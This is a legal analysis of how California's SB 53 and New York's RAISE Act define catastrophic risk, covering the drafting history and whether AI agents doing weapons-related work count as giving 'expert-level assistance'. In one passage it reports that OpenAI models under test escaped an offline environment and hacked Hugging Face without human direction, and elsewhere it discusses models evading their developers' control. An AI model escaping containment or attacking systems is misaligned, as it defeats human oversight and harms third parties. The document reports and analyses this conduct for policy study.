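# Expert Weapons Assistance and Autonomous Conduct in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

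## The two laws and their shared definition of catastrophic risk

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are state laws on the safety of the largest artificial intelligence models. Both rely on the term "catastrophic risk", which they define in almost the same words. One part of the definition covers a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. Another part covers a model that, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. A chatbot that explains how to make a nerve agent fits the first description, and a model that breaks into a bank's computers on its own initiative fits the second. It is less clear which description applies when a person tells an AI agent to carry out part of a weapons project, because the agent is both helping that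 person and acting itself.

### What an AI agent is

A model that only answers questions produces text, and a human decides what to do with it. If someone asks such a model which supplier stocks a piece of laboratory equipment, that person still has to place the order.

An AI agent is a model connected to tools that let it take a series of actions towards a goal. The model still produces only text, but some of that text consists of tool calls, which are instructions that other software carries out, such as running code, sending an email or placing an order. The software returns the result to the model, which uses it to write the next tool call, and the loop runs until the task is finished or someone stops it. Given the same request about equipment, an agent could search the catalogues, compare prices, fill in the order form and pay. The human an agent acts for is its principal, who may approve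 every step, check in occasionally, or see only the result.

Sometimes no principal asked for the action. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested broke out of an offline environment, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), OpenAI called the attack evidence that agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed".

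The word "agent" does not appear in either law's definitions. Both laws define an "artificial intelligence model" as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy" and infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence "physical or virtual environments". A tool call that runs code or places an order is such an output, so acting through tools does not exclude a model from either law.

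### Whom the laws cover, and since when

Governor Gavin Newsom approved SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). It came into force in January 2026, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

Governor Kathy Hochul approved a first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025, on condition that the legislature pass agreed amendments, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The amending bill replaced the original article with a new one, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes as aligned with California's law. Hochul signed the amending bill in March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As of December 2026, only California's law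 is in force, and any account of the RAISE Act from before March 2026 describes the earlier text.

Both laws apply to a "frontier developer", which they define as a person who has trained, or begun training, a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes the original training run and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities.

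These thresholds leave out most of the industry. Singer and Phillips-Robins of the Carnegie Endowment reported in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (2025) that outside analysts put only a few models above the computing threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. The latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek fell below it, although US government testing had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models. The California Legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future. Buying an AI product does not by itself make a business a frontier developer.

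The laws require disclosure from developers. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. Frontier developers of any size must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Large developers face civil penalties for violations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for legislators shortly before the final vote, called the approach "very light-touch".

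Neither law makes any act by a model, or any use of one, a crime. The definition names crimes only to describe conduct, through the phrase "if the conduct had been committed by a human". Someone who uses an agent to build a weapon is liable under other laws. The classification of the agent's work matters to the developer because it affects what the developer must assess and disclose.

### The definition, part by part

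Both laws define catastrophic risk narrowly. In paraphrase, it is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's handling of a frontier model will materially contribute to mass harm in a single incident where the model does one of three listed things.

**"Foreseeable and material risk."** The legislatures did not define "foreseeable" or "material." Lawyers ordinarily call a risk foreseeable if a reasonable person in the same position could have anticipated it, and material if it is significant enough to affect a decision. Because the definition concerns future harm, a developer can face a catastrophic risk before anyone has been harmed. The risk must also involve the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model. Deploying a model means making it available to outsiders, so "use" covers models that never leave the company. "Storage" presumably covers models that thieves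 could copy.

A model can **"materially contribute"** to a harm without being its only or main cause. This matters for weapons because a human will usually have chosen the target, found the money, and released the agent or set off the device. That person's role does not rule out a material contribution by the model. The legislatures also did not say how large a contribution must be to count as material.

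The harm threshold is met if more than 50 people die or are seriously injured, or if property damage and loss exceed $1 billion. On the natural reading, deaths and serious injuries count together, so an attack that killed 25 people and seriously injured 30 would qualify. The definition has no rule for combining harm to people with harm to property, so an attack with 40 deaths and $900 million in damage would fall short. Property includes intangible property, which seems to cover data and software. A fall in share value does not count under a section of the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, the Assembly's version of the amending bill, and the California committee's analysis lists the same rule for SB 53.

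Both laws count only harm that arises from a single incident, so harms from separate events do not add up. If a model helped a hundred people each poison one victim in unrelated attacks, the hundred deaths would not meet the threshold. Neither law defines where one incident ends and another begins. A single release of a contagious pathogen is probably best read as one incident, even if the deaths occur over months and in many countries, because the harm has to arise from the incident but need not all happen at once.

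**The three provisions.** The incident has to involve "a frontier model doing any of the following", and a list comes next:

- The assistance provision: "providing expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a CBRN weapon.
- The autonomous-conduct provision: "engaging in conduct with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", where the conduct is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it.
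- The control-evasion provision: "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

All three items on the list describe what the model does, not what a human did with it or meant to do. Since "any" of the three is enough, one incident can fit two of them.

The definition excludes risk from information that is publicly accessible from a source other than a foundation model, risk from lawful activity of the federal government, and harm involving other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

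### Both the harm and the listed act

A risk is catastrophic only if the foreseeable harm meets the threshold and would come from an incident in which the model does something described in one of the three provisions.

Some summaries lose this link between the harm and the listed acts. *California's SB 53*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank on data policy, joins four items with "or", so that any one of them would be enough: the casualties or damage, expert-level weapons assistance, crime or a cyberattack without meaningful human intervention, and evasion of control. It also gives the threshold as "50 or more" people, when it should be more than 50. Singer and Phillips-Robins correctly say that the deaths, injuries or losses have to result from one of the listed acts.

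Two examples show the difference. If a model gives expert help with a crude chemical device that could foreseeably injure ten people at most, the help fits the assistance provision, but the harm is too small to count as a catastrophic risk. If engineers rely on a model's bad advice about a dam, and the dam fails and kills two hundred people, the harm is far above the threshold, but the model did nothing on the list. Both would be catastrophic risks under the four-item version, but neither is under the statutes.

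In the Hugging Face attack, a real case of the same kind, models that no human had directed broke into another company's systems. This looks very much like the conduct in the autonomous-conduct provision, but no public account suggests more than 50 casualties or a billion dollars in losses. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not reach the attack, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called this a mistake. Because the definition is about risk, though, a developer could reasonably treat a small attack as evidence that a much larger one is foreseeable, and the risk of the larger one would then belong in its assessments. But the duty to report harm from a catastrophic risk begins only when the risk has materialized.

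### The two texts side by side

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk differs from New York's current one only in form. California writes "50" where New York writes "fifty", and repeats the billion dollars in numerals. California ends each of its three provisions with a full stop, while New York joins its provisions with semicolons and an "or". The "or" doesn't change the meaning, because "any of the following" introduces both lists. The exclusions also match in substance.

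That result holds for the enacted law as well as for the bill. The New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), the codified text as revised on 3 April, keeps the definition from the Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the amending bill as introduced on 8 January 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster also concludes, in *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, that the two laws use the same definition. The definitions of supporting terms, including "frontier model", "deploy" and "critical safety incident", also match apart from numbering and punctuation. New York adds four definitions, three for the state officials and offices that run the law and one for "person".

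Outside the definition, the two laws' findings differ in a way that could matter to a court. California's findings express concern about catastrophic risks "from both malicious uses and malfunctions", and give AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples. The matching sentence in New York's findings ends after "catastrophic risks". A California judge interpreting the three provisions would therefore have a brief official indication of their purpose, which a New York judge would have to take from California's findings.

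### Interpretation so far

As of December 2026, no court appears to have interpreted the definition, and no agency in either state appears to have published an interpretation of it. California's action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack has come closest to testing it. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced that Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on the company at the end of September. He sued on 16 November. But the Los Angeles Times reports that the suit is based on a public nuisance claim and a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices, and Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) describes it similarly. A court could decide those claims without interpreting "catastrophic risk."

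Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by not publishing risk assessments, contrary to its own commitments. No authority has ruled on the allegation.

New York's law is not yet in force, so there have been no live cases in which to interpret it. The state has set up an office within the Department of Financial Services to administer the law, and the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* describes the department's guidance on registration and filing dates. Attorney General Letitia James announced an enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

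New York may still produce the first official interpretation of "catastrophic risk", because its new office can adopt rules that implement the act. California's Department of Technology must only review SB 53's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" each year from January 2027 and recommend changes to the Legislature. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), does not include "catastrophic risk" in that review.

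## How the wording changed from SB 1047 to the March 2026 amendment

California and New York reached their shared definition through redrafting from August 2024 to March 2026. Earlier versions worded the weapons and autonomy parts differently, and some clearly covered a model that made a weapon itself. The drafts are therefore useful but incomplete evidence of how the current wording applies to an AI agent.

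The table gives the five main versions in order of date.

| Version | Weapons clause | Human involvement | Crimes and cyberattacks | Aiding, soliciting and intervening people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, passed August 2024, then vetoed | "creation or use" of a CBRN weapon, with mass casualties | "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | Any Penal Code crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | Soliciting or aiding and abetting a crime counts, as do "precise instructions" for a cyberattack |
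| RAISE Act, passed June 2025 | "creation or use" of a CBRN weapon | "no meaningful human intervention" | Any crime in New York's penal law that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Soliciting or aiding and abetting counts; harm by an intervening person counts only on conditions |
| SB 53, draft of 8 July 2025 | "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a CBRN weapon | "limited human intervention", for crimes only | Extortion, theft, serious or violent felonies; any cyberattack | "Conduct or assist in a cyberattack"; no words on aiding other crimes |
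| SB 53, signed September 2025 | Same as the July draft | "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | Murder, assault, extortion, theft; cyberattacks | None |
| RAISE Act, amended March 2026 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | None |

### SB 1047 and "critical harm"

SB 1047, Senator Wiener's first attempt at a law on frontier models, went much further than SB 53 does. It would have barred a developer from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would "cause or materially enable a critical harm". The Assembly and Senate passed the bill on 28 and 29 August 2024 (Crouse, 2024, *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*).

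Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington & Burling, listed the harms SB 1047 covered: mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage caused by CBRN weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or unsupervised AI acts that would be criminal if a human did them. A catch-all provision covered other grave harms of comparable severity.

Under the weapons clause, a harm was critical if the model had caused or materially enabled the creation or use of a weapon and mass casualties followed. The clause applied whether the model had explained a synthesis to someone or had ordered the ingredients and run the equipment itself.

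The autonomy clause was also broad. It covered almost any serious crime, as well as soliciting a crime or aiding and abetting one. California's Penal Code makes it a crime to manufacture a weapon of mass destruction without lawful authority, so an agent that built one with little supervision would probably have fitted both clauses. An agent that, with little supervision, helped a human build one could also have fitted both. A developer would rarely have needed to decide between the clauses under SB 1047.

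Help with cyberattacks also counted. *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*, from the security professionals' association ASIS, describes a clause about a model that "provides precise instructions" for an attack on critical infrastructure.

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection later quoted passages of his veto message in which he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. In those passages, he did not object to the wording of "critical harm". The veto explains why California started again with a lighter law, but not why the next drafters rewrote the weapons and autonomy clauses.

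### New York's first version

The New York Legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a definition of "critical harm" that reused much of SB 1047's wording. It covered at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused or materially enabled by a large developer's model through either a CBRN weapon or autonomous criminal conduct. The legislature left out SB 1047's separate cyberattack clause and its catch-all clause.

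New York also made the autonomy clause harder to satisfy by requiring "no meaningful human intervention", where SB 1047 had required "limited" human involvement. The list of crimes and the wording on soliciting and on aiding and abetting stayed as broad as before.

Under New York's earlier definition, harm inflicted by an intervening human counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the harm was a reasonably foreseeable consequence of those activities, and better design, security or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced it. This test suited the weapons clause well, since a human would usually release the weapon. The current definition has no such test and relies instead on the requirements that the risk be foreseeable and that the model "materially contribute" to the harm.

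The same act also required developers to report certain safety incidents, including a model autonomously behaving in a way "other than at the request of a user". That phrase would have settled many questions about agents by making the user's request the dividing line. The current autonomous-conduct provision does not mention requests.

### SB 53 in July 2025

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The bill then dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. On 9 July, Encode AI (2025), an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, welcomed amendments that Wiener had announced to expand it. The amendments drew on a report by an expert working group that Newsom had convened after his veto.

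The expanded draft is the source of most of the current wording. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, sets it out in detail. The draft defined catastrophic risk as a risk of mass harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct involving a dangerous capability". A dangerous capability was the capacity of a foundation model to do any of four things:

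- provide expert-level assistance in the creation or release of a CBRN weapon
- "conduct or assist in a cyberattack"
- engage, "with limited human intervention", in conduct that would be extortion, theft, or a serious or violent felony if a human committed it
- evade the control of its developer or user

The July draft covered helping with a cyberattack as well as carrying one out, however much a human was involved. For example, it applied if a criminal used a model to write malware, closely supervised the work, and then personally broke into a hospital's network.

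The weapons clause changed more than any other between SB 1047 and this draft. Under SB 1047, the test was whether someone created or used a weapon with the model's material help, while SB 53 focused on the kind of help the model gave and required it to be expert-level. That wording suits a model that advises a human, but it is less clear how it applies to a model that does the work itself, which the older clause easily covered.

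The draft covered a narrower range of crimes than SB 1047, but still a wide one. California's Penal Code defines serious and violent felonies by lists that include arson, kidnapping and robbery. The list of violent felonies also includes using a weapon of mass destruction against people. Manufacturing one is a separate offence not on that list, so the autonomy clause already overlapped much less with weapons work.

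At the July hearing Wiener agreed to further amendments that lowered the threshold from more than 100 people to more than 50 and added murder and assault by name. They would also have required developers to report, as a critical safety incident, the first time a model reached the developer's own threshold for a dangerous capability. The amendments did not change "limited human intervention" or "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", so both phrases were removed after 16 July.

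### What changed in September 2025

PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* (2025) lists two more amended versions, dated 2 and 5 September. The changes were large enough for the bill to go back to committee, where the chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said on 11 September that it had been "substantially amended on the Assembly floor", according to CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

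For that hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed what had been narrowed "to address opposition concerns". Much of the list concerned the duties on developers. Legislators removed the planned independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. Three items bear on the definition:

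- The drafters folded "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk".
- They added the exclusions for public information and lawful federal activity, and the rule that a fall in share value does not count.
- They limited some kinds of critical safety incident to events that actually cause harm.

In the July version, the four items described what a model had the capacity to do. The signed law folded one term into the other and rewrote the items as acts, changing "provide" to "providing". Removing the separate term also removed the duty to report when a model first crossed a dangerous-capability threshold.

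The exclusion for public information was a partial return to SB 1047, which had also excluded harms from information that was reasonably accessible to the public. The July draft of SB 53 had no such exclusion.

The changes that matter most to the autonomous-conduct provision are missing from the committee's list, unless its general entry for "narrowing and refining various definitions" covers them. The drafters replaced "limited human intervention" with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". They moved cyberattacks under that condition, so a cyberattack under a human's meaningful supervision no longer counted. They also deleted "assist", the general category of serious or violent felonies, and the phrase "scheme, or course of conduct".

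The committee's September analysis gave no specific reason for any of these changes, and the business groups' objections it quoted do not explain them either. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations complained about the focus on large developers, the protection of trade secrets, the whistleblower rules and the penalties, but did not ask for a narrower autonomy clause in the quoted passages. The amendments had been in print only since late the previous week, and the committee warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions.

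SB 53's new autonomy wording combines phrases found in two earlier bills. SB 1047 had "oversight, intervention, or supervision", and New York's bill had "no meaningful". The committee compared New York's bill with SB 53 in its July and September analyses, so borrowing is plausible, although neither analysis mentions any.

### How New York came to adopt California's text

New York governors often sign a bill in return for a second one, called a chapter amendment, that changes the first. Governor Hochul made such a deal with the legislature over the RAISE Act, which she approved in December 2025, almost three months after SB 53 became law. In announcing her approval, she described the act as building on California's framework and as part of a common benchmark for the leading technology states.

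The chapter amendment replaced "critical harm" with California's "catastrophic risk." This removed the broad list of crimes, the words on soliciting and on aiding and abetting, and the clause on intervening human actors. California's definition includes the phrase "no meaningful," which New York's earlier wording may have inspired.

New York's act still requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days in ordinary cases. The legislature evidently kept some terms it cared about and accepted California's definition, perhaps in exchange for uniformity. The governor's office and legislative leaders negotiated in private, and the amendment's findings don't explain the choice of definition, so there is no public evidence that anyone weighed the old weapons clause against the new one.

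### What the drafts suggest about an agent's weapons work

A court interpreting SB 53 would start with the statute's words and turn to its history if they were ambiguous. When a legislature deletes a phrase from a bill, California courts often infer that it did not want the law to cover what the phrase described. That inference is clearest for cyberattacks, because the July draft covered a model that assisted a human attacker and the final text does not mention assistance. A court would be reluctant to interpret the law as covering such assistance.

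The drafts give mixed evidence on whether the weapons provision covers a model that makes a weapon entirely on its own. The July draft used "conduct or assist in" for cyberattacks, which suggests a distinction between carrying out an act and helping with it, but for weapons it mentioned only assistance. A strict reader could conclude that a model acting alone is outside the weapons provision.

The committee's examples fit that reading. It contrasted a search engine, which might point someone to information about deadly pathogens, with a frontier model that could "guide a user" in making a new pathogen. The July draft also told developers to describe how they tested for risks from "malfunctions, misuse, and foundation models evading the control" of people. Weapons assistance fits most naturally under misuse, where a human supplies the intention.

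But a model that carries out a task on someone's instructions is assisting that person, just as it is when it explains how to do the task. The drafts don't limit assistance to advice. No substantive words were removed from the weapons clause between the July draft and the final law, while the drafters narrowed the autonomy clause. It would be odd to read this history as a decision to drop agents that carry out weapons work, which SB 1047 had covered. The drafters are also very unlikely to have overlooked agents, since both committee analyses described systems that make plans, act on the web and delegate tasks to other agents "with little to no human oversight".

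In July, when the draft still asked only for "limited" human intervention, the committee explained the autonomy clause by writing that models could commit crimes because of their ability to operate "with minimal or no human prompting". It used the same sentence in September, when the test had become "no meaningful" oversight. The sentence cannot have been written to explain the stricter test, so it is weaker evidence than it first appears that a few human instructions are compatible with "no meaningful" oversight.

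New York's history adds little to this. Its legislature removed "aiding and abetting" while replacing an entire article to match another state's law, whereas a legislature that strikes a single phrase has probably thought about that phrase. The removal is therefore much weaker evidence of what New York's members wanted than California's removal of "assist" is for California's.

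## What counts as expert-level assistance with a weapon

Neither law defines the key terms in its assistance provision, which covers "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a CBRN weapon. In AGORA's copy, SB 53 defines twelve terms, but not "assistance", "expert-level" or "weapon". The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act, defines sixteen terms and also omits these three. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection restated the provision for legislators in September 2025 without explaining it. Courts and developers therefore have to interpret the terms from ordinary usage, the rest of the statute and comparable laws.

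### Doing the work and explaining it

The drafts do not limit assistance to advice. In ordinary English, the word also covers doing some of the work, as when a research assistant runs experiments.

"Assistance" suggests that someone else is doing the main job, so a developer could argue that an agent that carries out an entire weapons project has gone past assisting. If a building firm puts up a house while the owner is abroad, most people would say that the firm built it for the owner, not that it assisted the owner in building it. But the provision concerns assistance in "the creation" of a weapon, and it sets no minimum share of the work for the human. Someone who decides to have a weapon made, specifies it and pays for the materials takes part in its creation even if hired chemists do all the laboratory work, and it would be natural enough to say that the chemists assisted.

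The rest of the statute supports the broader meaning, though some of the support is weak. Both laws' definition of an AI model covers outputs that influence physical environments, and if a model's outputs can amount to actions, so can the help it gives through them. However, the wording closely follows a general definition of an AI system from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, and it describes what a model is, not what counts as assistance.

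The consequences of reading "assistance" to mean only explanation are a better argument against that narrow meaning. Under it, a model that told a user how to carry out a difficult step would fall under the provision, but a model that carried out the step for the user would not, even though it left the user with less to do and fewer chances to make a mistake. The autonomous-conduct provision would not fill this gap, because making a weapon is not one of the crimes it lists and it does not apply to a supervised model. Nothing in either law suggests that a legislature wanted the gap. The public-information exclusion also fits the broader meaning, since it removes only "information" and so leaves room for other kinds of help.

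Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* takes the broader view without arguing for it. One example it gives of a catastrophic risk is the use of a frontier model to generate designs for new biological weapons, in which case the model has done part of the work itself.

### Whether someone has to be helped

Assistance is normally given to someone. It would be strange to say that a chemist working alone on her own project, or a model that made a weapon for nobody, was "providing assistance". But the provision doesn't specify a recipient, such as "a person" or "a user", so a lawyer could argue that contributing to a weapon's creation is enough, whoever is creating it.

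The closest judicial discussion is in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), a case about the federal ban on supporting foreign terrorist organisations. The Court decided that people who campaigned independently for such a group's cause were not providing it with a "service". It relied on a dictionary that defined a service as, among other things, "an act done for the benefit or at the command of another", and on the word "to" in "to a foreign terrorist organization", which it read as indicating a connection between the service and the group. The dictionary argument carries over fairly well to the state provision, because "assistance" also implies someone who benefits, but the argument from "to" does not, because the provision lacks that word.

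On balance, the better reading is that the model must be assisting a person, but that person need not have asked for each step or even understood it. The model does not have to know what it is helping with either. The federal material-support law applies only to a supporter who knows or intends that the support will go towards a crime, whereas the state provision has no mental element. If a user tells an agent that he is working on a pesticide, and the agent designs part of a chemical weapon for him, the agent has provided assistance. Requiring knowledge would have badly weakened the provision, since people who want weapons have good reason to lie about their purpose, and it would have raised the question of what a model can be said to know.

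It is less certain whether the recipient must be human. Agents often delegate work to other agents, and if a human's agent passes part of a weapons job to another model, the human is still getting help from both. If no human is directing either model, one model's contribution to the other's project is still literally assistance in the creation of a weapon. A single model that splits a job among copies of itself is harder to classify. Treating one copy as another's assistant would make the outcome depend on how the software divides the work, which neither legislature seems likely to have intended.

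### What the federal definition can and cannot supply

The material-support law in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* defines "expert advice or assistance" as "advice or assistance derived from scientific, technical or other specialized knowledge". Such help is a form of "material support or resources", which Section 2339A makes it a crime to provide knowing or intending that it will be used to prepare or carry out any of a long list of offences. The list includes federal crimes involving biological weapons, chemical weapons and nuclear materials, so a human who knowingly gave the kind of help described in the assistance provision could be guilty under Section 2339A.

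Congress added "expert advice or assistance" to the list in 2001. A federal district court held the phrase too vague in 2004, and Congress supplied that definition later the same year. The plaintiffs in *Holder* wanted, among other things, to teach members of the Kurdistan Workers' Party, a designated terrorist organisation, how to petition the United Nations for relief. The Court held that this fell "comfortably" within the definition because such teaching draws on specialised knowledge. The plaintiffs objected that words like "specialized" and "general" are matters of degree, and gave a geography course as an example. The Court replied that they were not proposing to teach geography, and did not clarify the boundary.

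The federal definition is useful for reading the state laws because it measures expertise by the knowledge behind the help and does not require the helper to hold a qualification, so the same approach could apply to a model. Congress also wrote "advice or assistance", which suggests that assistance includes something besides advice, although lawyers often pair words that mean nearly the same thing. *Holder* suggests that a developer whose model plainly gave expert help with a weapon would probably not succeed in arguing that "expert-level" is too vague because some tasks are borderline.

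Other parts do not transfer. "Expert advice or assistance" is one item on a federal list that also includes financial services, training, false documentation, facilities, personnel and transportation. Congress did not need to make the phrase cover a driver or a fundraiser, because other items already did. The state provision uses the single word "assistance" for every kind of help, so the federal list does not show that driving or fundraising falls outside it. A court could not simply read the list into the state provision either, since most of the federal items do not require expertise.

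The state legislatures also wrote "expert-level" where Congress wrote "expert". The federal definition depends on the source of the help, regardless of its quality. Even a qualified chemist's bad advice meets it, because that advice derives from scientific knowledge. Almost everything a model outputs about chemistry also derives from scientific knowledge, including an explanation of acids for a twelve-year-old. If a court applied the federal definition to the state provision, the word "level" would have no effect.

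Finally, Congress limited the definition to the section in which it appears, and neither state law refers to it. Section 2339A carries up to 15 years in prison, or life if someone dies. Courts have stronger reasons for caution when reading a criminal statute with such severe penalties than when reading a law about publishing assessments.

### Three readings of "expert-level"

"Expert-level" could refer to the knowledge that goes into the help, the difficulty of the task, or the quality of the result. The choice matters most for ordinary work in large quantities, which agents are often good at. Suppose someone making a weapon gives an agent several hundred small jobs, such as sorting files, filling in forms, comparing prices and copying figures into a table. A careful office worker with no scientific training could do any one of them. The agent finishes them all in an afternoon without a mistake,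 while one person would have needed weeks.

On the knowledge reading, help is expert-level if it draws on knowledge that experts have and other people generally do not. Of the three readings, this is the closest to the federal definition. The agent's work does not qualify, because filling in a form correctly, even three hundred times, takes no specialised knowledge. The answer would change if the agent had drawn up the list of jobs itself, because knowing which several hundred things a weapons project needs, and in what order, could well be expert knowledge even if each of them is simple.

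On the task reading, help is expert-level if people would normally need an expert to do the task. People don't normally need an expert to sort files, so the agent's work again seems not to qualify. But the answer depends on what counts as one task. Each job is clerical on its own, but together they might amount to running the administration of a complicated technical project, for which an organisation would hire an experienced manager. The provision gives no rule for grouping tasks, so a developer that assessed each request separately would reach a different answer from one that assessed the whole project.

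On the result reading, help is expert-level if it is as good as an expert's. The agent's work easily meets that definition, since no expert would have done it better or as fast. But a calculator's addition also meets it, being as good as a mathematician's, and nobody would call that expert-level help. The reading makes sense only for tasks that experts do better than other people. With that restriction, the agent's run of jobs is a close case. Experts are no better than others at copying one figure, though an experienced person may well make fewer mistakes over several hundred steps. Speed alone should probably not count, because fifty office workers could match it without being experts.

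The suffix "-level" supports the result reading. An expert-level chess program plays as well as an expert, however it chooses its moves, and AI researchers commonly use the phrase this way when they compare a model's scores with those of human specialists. The rest of the provision supports a link to difficulty, because the legislatures presumably added "expert-level" to exclude ordinary help. The most sensible interpretation combines the two, so that help is expert-level if it is about as good as an expert's, on a matter where expertise makes a real difference. The provision would then usually exclude the run of routine jobs but often cover planning the run.

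Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, omits "expert-level" and describes the provision as covering a model "aiding in the creation or release" of a weapon. "Aiding" is a reasonable paraphrase of "providing assistance", but without "expert-level" the provision would cover help with all of the several hundred routine jobs, and even with correcting the spelling in the weapon-maker's notes.

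The legislatures did not specify what level or field of expertise counts as "expert-level". In the life sciences alone, an expert could be a recent PhD or one of the few people who have worked in a state weapons programme, and a model might match the first years before the second. Developers set their own thresholds for testing, and they do not all compare their models with the same kind of expert. The term "expert-level" describes the assistance and is not grammatically limited to weapons science. An agent that handled customs paperwork as well as a professional freight broker would be giving expert-level assistance of a kind, and whether the provision covered it would depend on whether the paperwork was part of the weapon's creation or release.

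The level of the help is also separate from what researchers call uplift, which is how much more someone can achieve with a model's help than without it. A specialist might receive advice of the highest quality but already know all of it. That help would meet the assistance provision, but the developer could reply that the model did not "materially contribute" to the harm. The case of a complete beginner is more awkward, because they might gain most from patient teaching at the level of a first-year university course, which is not expert-level on any of the three readings. The model's contribution could be large, but the risk would still not count unless the teaching reached expert level at some point.

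### Which activities belong to "creation or release"

The provision covers help with either making or releasing a weapon. It therefore applies to a model that helps make a weapon that a human later releases, and to a model that helps release a weapon made without AI. "Release", which replaced the earlier bills' "use", suits a gas or a pathogen better than a nuclear bomb, which people would normally say is detonated. A court is unlikely to exclude nuclear detonation for that reason, since the provision lists nuclear weapons by name, but "use" would have been less awkward.

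A weapons project involves much work besides making the weapon and setting it off. The table applies the two words to five kinds of this other work, without yet considering whether the help is expert-level.

| Activity | Where it fits best | Where it fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Test planning | Creation, if the test shows whether a design works; release, if it concerns how the weapon spreads | Hardly anywhere |
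| Purchasing | Creation, if the purchase is of materials or equipment | Buying a finished weapon to keep |
| Transport | Creation, if parts go to a workshop; release, if the weapon goes to its target | Moving a finished weapon between stores |
| Concealment | Creation, if the disguise is built into the weapon | Hiding the project from the police; covering tracks after an attack |
| Fundraising | Creation, but only on a loose reading of "in" | Most cases |

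Test planning is the easiest of the five to classify, because testing is a normal part of making anything that has to work. Purchasing is nearly as easy, since nobody can make a weapon without materials, but "expert-level" limits the provision more here. Ordering common laboratory equipment takes no expertise, while working out which of several materials would serve, or finding a supplier when the usual ones refuse, might take a good deal.

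Whether transport, concealment and fundraising count depends on the word "in". Help can make a weapon's creation possible without being help in the creation, and paying the rent on a workshop is arguably an example. The federal law has wider wording. It applies to support for use "in preparation for, or in carrying out" an offence, whereas neither state law includes "in preparation for" or anything like it. The federal law also expressly lists transportation, safehouses and financial services, and a human who raised money for a chemical attack, knowing its purpose, would be providing material support.

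An agent that raises money for a weapon-maker, however skilfully, probably falls outside the assistance provision unless it also helps with the weapon itself. *Holder* could support a broader reading, because the Court accepted that money given for a terrorist group's peaceful work frees up other funds for violence. But the Court relied on an explicit finding by Congress that any contribution to such a group facilitates its crimes. The state laws contain no equivalent finding, and their provision covers help with a weapon, whereas Congress was concerned with whole organisations.

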